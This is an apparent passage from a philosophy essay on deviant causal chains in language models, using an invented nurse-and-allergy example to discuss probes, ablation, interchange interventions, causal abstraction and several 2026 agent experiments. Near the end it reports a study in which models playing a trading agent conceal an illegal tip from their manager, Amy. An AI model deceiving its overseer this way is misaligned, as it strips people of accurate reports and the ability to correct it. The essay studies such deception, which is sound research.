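The climber's wishes give him a reason to let go, so we can judge his movement by his own standard. But if the model has no wishes, we have to judge its advice by medical standards and by the nurse's interest in a safe answer. Calling the caution path deviant then means that the model's advice doesn't depend on what makes it good advice, not that the model failed to act on its reasons.

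This standard also helps with the doctor who refuses to prescribe anything when she hears the word "allergic". What she knows supports finding out more before giving the patient any drug, but not the firm advice that he must not have amoxicillin. If the model had told the nurse to check what the patient was allergic to, a general caution signal would have been a good way to reach that answer.

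## What would show that a network's pathway is not deviant

The nurse's model could have reached its advice about amoxicillin through the drug's class, or through a caution signal that would have suppressed any prescription. Researchers should be able to find out which path produced the advice, because they can change one state of a neural network and see how its output changes. Nobody can do the same to the climber's nervous system in the middle of his panic to see what his hands would do. The right account of deviance determines what researchers should change in the network and what they should expect to see.

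### Removing the allergy

A researcher might start with a probe, a small separate program that tries to recover some property of the input from the network's activity. If the probe can recover the allergy, the activity contains that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, explain why this doesn't show that the network uses the information. If we throw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word.

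She could then *ablate* the feature, which means deleting only the activity that represents the allergy. If the model stops advising against amoxicillin, the allergy was a cause of its advice. But the model would stop on either path, because without an allergy nothing raises the caution signal. Similarly, if we take away the climber's wish to be rid of his partner, his hands stay closed. She can therefore use ablation to distinguish Larry's haircut from his cream soda, but not to distinguish letting go from losing one's grip.

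### Four tests with imaginary numbers

Each of the main accounts of action suggests a further test. The table applies these tests to the class path and to two kinds of caution path. A flat caution signal is equally strong for any penicillin allergy, while a graded one is stronger when the allergy is more likely. The numbers are invented and give the percentage probability that the model advises against the drug.

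| Change | Account | Class path | Flat caution | Graded caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Delete the allergy feature | Any causal theory | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hold the caution signal at its usual low level | Directness | 96 | 4 | 4 |
| Make the allergy 50 per cent likely | Sensitivity | 50 | 96 | 50 |
| Make the allergy 10 per cent likely | Sensitivity | 13 | 96 | 13 |
| Ask about azithromycin | Ability | 4 | 96 | 96 |
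| Say that the dose is for a supervised allergy test | Goals | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Holding the caution signal down separates the class path from both caution paths. Tracing and blocking intermediate states is therefore a good way to find out what the allergy acts through, but it doesn't show which of those states are the wrong ones. On the usual definition, which Millière and Buckner give, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if and only if some possible change to *X* would change *Y*, or its probability, while every other variable stays fixed. If we list only the allergy, the caution signal and the advice, the allergy is a direct cause on the class path and an indirect one on the caution paths. But the class path may also have an intermediate state, which records that the allergy and the drug belong to the same class. Once we add this state to the list, the allergy isn't a direct cause on any path.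 Brand had the same difficulty with the motor commands that come between an intention and a movement.

To test sensitivity, the researcher replaces the state that represents a definite allergy with states from prompts in which the allergy is less likely. The flat signal stays the same, but the graded signal tracks the likelihood as closely as the class path does, much as the squeamish climber's fear grows with what he intends. A flat response isn't always a fault either, since a careful doctor might refuse to give amoxicillin even if the patient had only a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous reaction. The researcher therefore has to change something that alters which answer is right, not just how strongly the allergy supports it.

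Asking about azithromycin does this, and it also exposes the graded signal. On an account based on ability, the researcher needs to ask many such questions, including some the model can't have met in training. The researcher could invent a drug called Tavorex and say in the prompt that it is a penicillin. A model that uses the class path should advise against Tavorex, but approve it if the prompt puts it in another class. A model that relies on a memorised list will get Tavorex wrong, but this shows only that its ability is narrow, like that of the man with the artificial hand.

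The last row changes the goal. Allergists sometimes give a patient a supervised dose of amoxicillin to find out whether he is still allergic, and a model that aimed to help would not object. But if the class path leads straight from the shared class to the advice, the model will still object. On Sehon's account, that means the model was not aiming to help the patient, even though its original advice depended on the fact that made it good advice. So this test is stricter than the others. It shows what the advice is for, if anything, and a path can fail it without being deviant in the climber's sense.

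### Making the outcome certain

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that leads to a similar test. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still want the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

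The formal version compares two policies, or rules for deciding what to do in each situation. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative. The agent intends a set of outcomes if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with those outcomes held as they would be under π,

and no smaller set of outcomes, in no smaller set of circumstances, satisfies this. An outcome also counts as intended if it belongs to such a set, which allows for people who act for several reasons together. The requirement that the set be as small as possible keeps out side effects, such as a newsletter that someone receives after giving to charity.

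The utilities and probabilities are the agent's own, and are hard to determine for a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, under which a system intends an outcome if its behaviour changes once we guarantee that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that would choose the best policy under every intervention and would switch policies only to gain something.

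One test of the behavioural definition of intention used GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By that definition, this change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get help.

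The definition does not exclude deviant chains in general, because neither of its versions restricts how the agent's wishes produce the behaviour. Ward and colleagues discuss Chisholm's nephew, whom they call Louis, and exclude his case because he doesn't know that the pedestrian is his uncle. But the climber knows whom he is dropping. If his partner were certain to come off the rope anyway, holding on would be just as good for him, so he satisfies the first version. He probably satisfies the behavioural version too, because in that case no thought of dropping his partner would have unnerved him, and his hands would have stayed closed.

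The loosening of the climber's grip was not a decision, so the definition doesn't apply to it, but this reply assumes the distinction that an account of deviance has to explain. Ward and colleagues can fairly say that they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action. Their assumption about choosing the best policy would exclude the nervous climber, since he would fail to unclip a latch if he needed to. But it does so by requiring a kind of sensitivity that the definition itself doesn't mention.

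The same weakness affects the nurse's model. Suppose she adds that the pharmacy's computer will block any penicillin for this patient, and the model stops advising against amoxicillin. It may have been aiming to prevent the dose, or the reassurance may have lowered the caution signal. Ward and colleagues report a similar difficulty with GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. They suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the word "C-4" appeared, or that the word made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In both cases, the added sentence would have affected the model's response in some way other than by guaranteeing the outcome.

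### Swapping states between runs

A researcher can avoid this problem by leaving the prompt alone and changing the network's internal state. The most useful way to do so is an interchange intervention, which replaces a state with the one the network has on another input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it in terms of causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that gives its value from the values of others. A *hard intervention* replaces some of these functions with constants, which fixes their variables' values. In an interchange intervention, the constants are the values those variables would take on a different input.

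For example, the researcher runs the nurse's question with "azithromycin" in place of "amoxicillin" and copies the state that represents the drug's class. She then puts this state into a run of the original question. The prompt still mentions amoxicillin, and any other changes in the network result from the swap. If the class path produced the model's original answer, the model should now approve the drug, but if either caution path did, it should still advise against it.

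To say exactly what the class path is, we can write down a simple causal model *H* with four variables:

- *A* is the class of drug the patient is allergic to;
- *D* is the class of the drug in the question;
- *S* is 1 if *A* = *D*, and otherwise 0; and
- *Y* is "advise against" if *S* = 1, and otherwise "approve".

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed system, such as the network *L*, and a simpler causal model, such as *H*. It requires two maps. One of them, τ, turns states of the network into states of *H*, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on *H*. Together they form an *exact transformation* if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

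τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*)).

This means that we get the same result whether we change the network and translate the outcome into *H*, or translate the change into *H* and make it there. In the special case that Geiger and colleagues call *constructive abstraction*, each variable of *H* has its own group of units in the network and a rule for computing its value from those units. No unit belongs to two groups, though some may belong to none.

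Their example is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if both checks have the same result. They show that a network of thirteen units implements this circuit. Two of the units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are 0 if the first two inputs match, and otherwise one of them is 1. The result of the first check therefore corresponds to whether these two units are equal, and neither unit represents it alone. So a network can spread a state over several units and still follow a simple procedure.

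Suppose our researcher makes 500 swaps with different allergies and drugs, and *H* correctly predicts 480 of the results, while a model with a caution signal predicts only 260. This would be good evidence that the allergy usually affects the advice through a comparison of classes. It is also close to what Peacocke wanted, because *H* provides the function that relates content to output, and the swaps test that function on the states that produce the network's answers.

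The 20 failures still matter because the network could compare classes in most cases and rely on caution in this one. The researcher therefore also has to make swaps in the run that produced the nurse's advice. Even a perfect mapping would describe only the route from the allergy to the advice, and wouldn't show that the model has reasons at all. It also wouldn't exclude heteromesial chains, because it would fit equally well if one of the variables were the decision of an engineer who always compared the classes correctly.

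### Mappings that fit too easily

Whether a state is a cause can depend on how we divide the system into variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit with the same inputs and output. One of its variables computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Another variable encodes whether the first two inputs match, but the output doesn't depend on it, so it is idle, like Larry's wish for a soda.

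Yet we can translate this circuit into the original one, in which both checks cause the output, by defining a new variable that is 1 when the idle check and the final answer have the same value. This variable always matches the result of comparing the last two inputs. In the new description, changing the first check while holding the second fixed changes the output. But in terms of the old variables, we have changed the idle check and the final answer together, and only the change to the final answer matters.

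Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network fits any algorithm if the map between them can be as complicated as we like. They also found perfect mappings for language models with random weights, which could not do the task. If researchers may use any map, we therefore learn nothing about the nurse's model from a good fit with *H*. We need a reason to prefer one map, just as Peacocke needs a reason to choose between descriptions of the same process. Geiger and colleagues think such questions are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. One sensible rule would be to fix a simple map in advance and then test it on drugs and allergies that were not used to choose it.

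An intervention can also activate a path that is normally dormant, making it look as if the network ordinarily uses that path. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem in 2023. It can arise when researchers change only one direction in a network's activity (a particular combination of many units), which is a common method.

For example, suppose the nurse's model uses the caution path, and its warning score is *c* + *v*, where *c* is the caution signal and *v* is a unit that is always 0. Another unit, *u*, is 1 for penicillins and −1 for other drugs, but nothing depends on it. In both the amoxicillin and azithromycin runs, *c* = 1 and *v* = 0, so the score is 1. The sum *u* + *v* is 1 in the amoxicillin run and −1 in the azithromycin run. The researcher swaps only this sum into the amoxicillin run, spreading the change equally over the two units. This lowers *u*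 from 1 to 0 and *v* from 0 to −1, so the score drops to 0 and the warning disappears, as if the model had been using the drug's class.

Swapping both units completely would have revealed the mistake, because it gives *u* = −1 and *v* = 0 and the score stays at 1. The misleading swap worked only because it gave *v* a value it never has on any real question. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' criterion counts some good explanations as illusions, and that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how they had trained and evaluated their method. The example still gives a reason to check that each unit stays within its normal range, and to try larger swaps as well as smaller ones.

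### Answers that depend on chance

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which makes it harder to say what a model would have answered to a different question. Suppose a poor model warns the nurse in half of its answers about amoxicillin and half of those about azithromycin. If she asks about amoxicillin and it warns her, we can't easily tell whether it would also have warned her if she had asked about azithromycin.

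We could answer by supposing that a hidden random number and the question together determine each of the model's answers. If the numbers that lead to a warning about amoxicillin also lead to one about azithromycin, the model would certainly have warned her. If they are exactly the numbers that lead to no warning about azithromycin, it certainly would not have. Both hypotheses fit everything we could observe about the model's answers. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, uses an example of this kind to show that the probability that the model would have warned her could be anything from 0 to 1.

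Beckers recommends treating the choice of each word as genuinely random. What the model would have said about azithromycin then has the same probabilities as what it says when we ask about azithromycin, so we can run it again with that question. In our example the probability of a warning is one half. Other researchers have proposed a method that favours alternative answers close to the actual one. Beckers objects that this method makes it unnecessarily hard to find the small changes to a question that would have led to a different answer, and we need those changes to test for deviance.

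This seems right for the nurse's question, as long as we compare probabilities and not single answers, which may change by chance. A change from 96 to 4 per cent is evidence about the path. Models that reason in writing before they answer are harder to test. The words a model happens to produce early on affect everything it writes later, so a fresh run may take a different path from the one we wanted to understand.

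### Experiments on language model agents

Three studies from 2026 tested whether the information available to a model controls what it does. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, move through a small maze presented as text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They recorded 3,194 decisions. Using probes on the model's activity before it started reasoning, they correctly identified whether it had the key in every held-out test case. After it had reasoned, the probes' accuracy fell to 89.5 per cent.

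They then estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move, given what the probes recovered about the maze and the preferences they inferred from the model's choices. This "belief-action gap" fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. So the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs and preferences better after reasoning, even though the probes recovered those beliefs less accurately. However, the inferred preferences predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it. Guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent right, so the estimate of the gap before reasoning is unreliable.

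Their interventions are more relevant to deviance. In 396 combinations, they paired a description of one situation with the beginning of the model's reasoning about another. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move it had chosen in the situation the reasoning came from, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had chosen in the situation described. The written reasoning was therefore a powerful cause of the move. But the nurse would not be reassured if her model's advice followed its notes even when they were about another patient. Adding one sentence that called the second-best move correct, without giving a reason, also changed the model's choice. This always happened when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and it happened in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95.

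Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues found a place in the model where the activity predicted well how firmly it had settled on a move. When they pushed that activity in a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as when they pushed it in a random direction. Replacing the whole state over the last twelve words or word fragments of the reasoning with one from another run changed the move as intended in 20.8 per cent of cases. These results show that being able to read a state is poor evidence of how it leads to action. Okcu and colleagues rightly warn that the model may still use the information, because they may have changed the wrong states.

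In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) changed the information in the prompt. In each test a model had to choose one of six actions, such as taking option A, deferring, or vetoing a plan. One field of the prompt determined the right action, which the scorer fixed beforehand. With the full prompt, the largest open-weight model was right 99.8 per cent of the time. When Jia removed only the decisive field, the model's accuracy fell to 3.7 per cent. In all 240 comparisons across four open-weight models, the full prompt did better than one whose decisive field came from another case.

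These results show that the action depends on the content of the field. Jia says "causal" here refers to changes in the prompt and the information it provides, not to an identified mechanism inside the model. In a smaller test, two commercial models were right every time when they were given only the decisive field, but that field contained the code for the correct action. Following it is more like obeying a note that says "don't give amoxicillin" than working out what an allergy implies. When the field came from a different case, one of the models, gpt-5.4-mini, still followed it 95.8 per cent of the time. Its actions depended on what the field contained but hardly at all on whether the field was relevant, and acting for a reason seems to require sensitivity to both.

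*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested what leads models to deceive. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played Alpha, a trading program that has used an illegal tip. Its manager, Amy, then receives a report on whether Alpha had inside information. To keep chance out of the results, Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured each answer before it picked one. This matters because, in a separate test, about one answer in five was false among cases where sampling could produce a false answer, and false answers occurred even when the model favoured the truth.

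If a model conceals the tip in order to mislead Amy, its preference for concealment should be weaker when she already knows. As expected, Gemma's preference was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. But the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. With positively framed questions it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, and with negatively framed questions only 8 and 1.

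Another test comes close to reproducing the climber's case. Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise quarterly returns, and varied whether concealing the tip would keep the gains or lose them. If the objective worked as a reason, it should have made the models conceal less when concealment was costly. Instead it made them conceal more in both cases, though less so when concealment was costly:

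| Effect of the objective on concealment (percentage points) | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment keeps the gains | +12 | +9 |
| Concealment loses the gains | +3 | +4 |

When concealment keeps the gains, the objective causes the behaviour it would justify. But it also causes some of the same behaviour when it would justify the opposite, much as a caution signal suppresses azithromycin. The models may associate talk of maximising returns with dishonest traders. The evidence is weak. Shkolnikov calls the comparison exploratory, and checks on whether the models had represented the payoffs correctly fell below standard in these conditions. A model that misrepresented who gains from a lie may still have been acting on its objective.

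Shkolnikov thinks it matters more whether the deceptive objective belongs to the model or comes from the prompt or training. He compares this with Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it, but that distinction concerns what a reason does, not where it came from. Marti seems to have acted on a wish that a hypnotist gave her, and a model could likewise act on an objective that somebody else gave it.

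### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a network can show what it believes or wants unless we also observe what it does in many situations. One of their examples is Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent, and act accordingly, without believing it. Her acceptance depends on what is at stake, while a belief should stay the same across situations and respond to evidence. Finding a state with a probe in one situation therefore doesn't show whether the network believes something or only accepts it.

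Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields and adjust them to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers first studied this by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching how the fish caught prey. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms can produce important results, but they think it is not the largest part of the explanation.

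Part of this is clearly right about deviance. We can't tell from a signal's strength alone whether it is caution or recognition of a drug's class. We can call it caution only because we know how it affects the advice about various drugs, and we need some knowledge of medicine to choose drugs that will reveal the difference. The swaps in an interchange intervention also depend on such choices. If every drug in the researcher's set were a penicillin, *H* and the caution model would make the same predictions.

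We can't always tell from behaviour which path produced a particular answer. Imagine a model that first compares the drug's class with the patient's allergy and warns the nurse if they match. If they don't match, a caution signal makes it warn her anyway. A second model has only the caution signal. Both models warn against every drug, so no list of questions about drugs would distinguish them. Yet when the nurse asks about amoxicillin, the first model warns her because the drug is a penicillin, while the second warns her only because of the caution signal. If we suppress that signal, the first model still warns her about amoxicillin and the second doesn't.

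Friedman and Duede could answer that this difference matters little in practice, since a hospital shouldn't rely on either model. That is a good answer to their main questions, such as whether we can trust a model or predict what it will do, but it doesn't tell us which reason led to the advice. Similarly, Davidson's poisoner may be a man who would have killed Charles sooner or later from either motive alone. Knowing this would tell us a good deal about his character, but not which motive he acted on.
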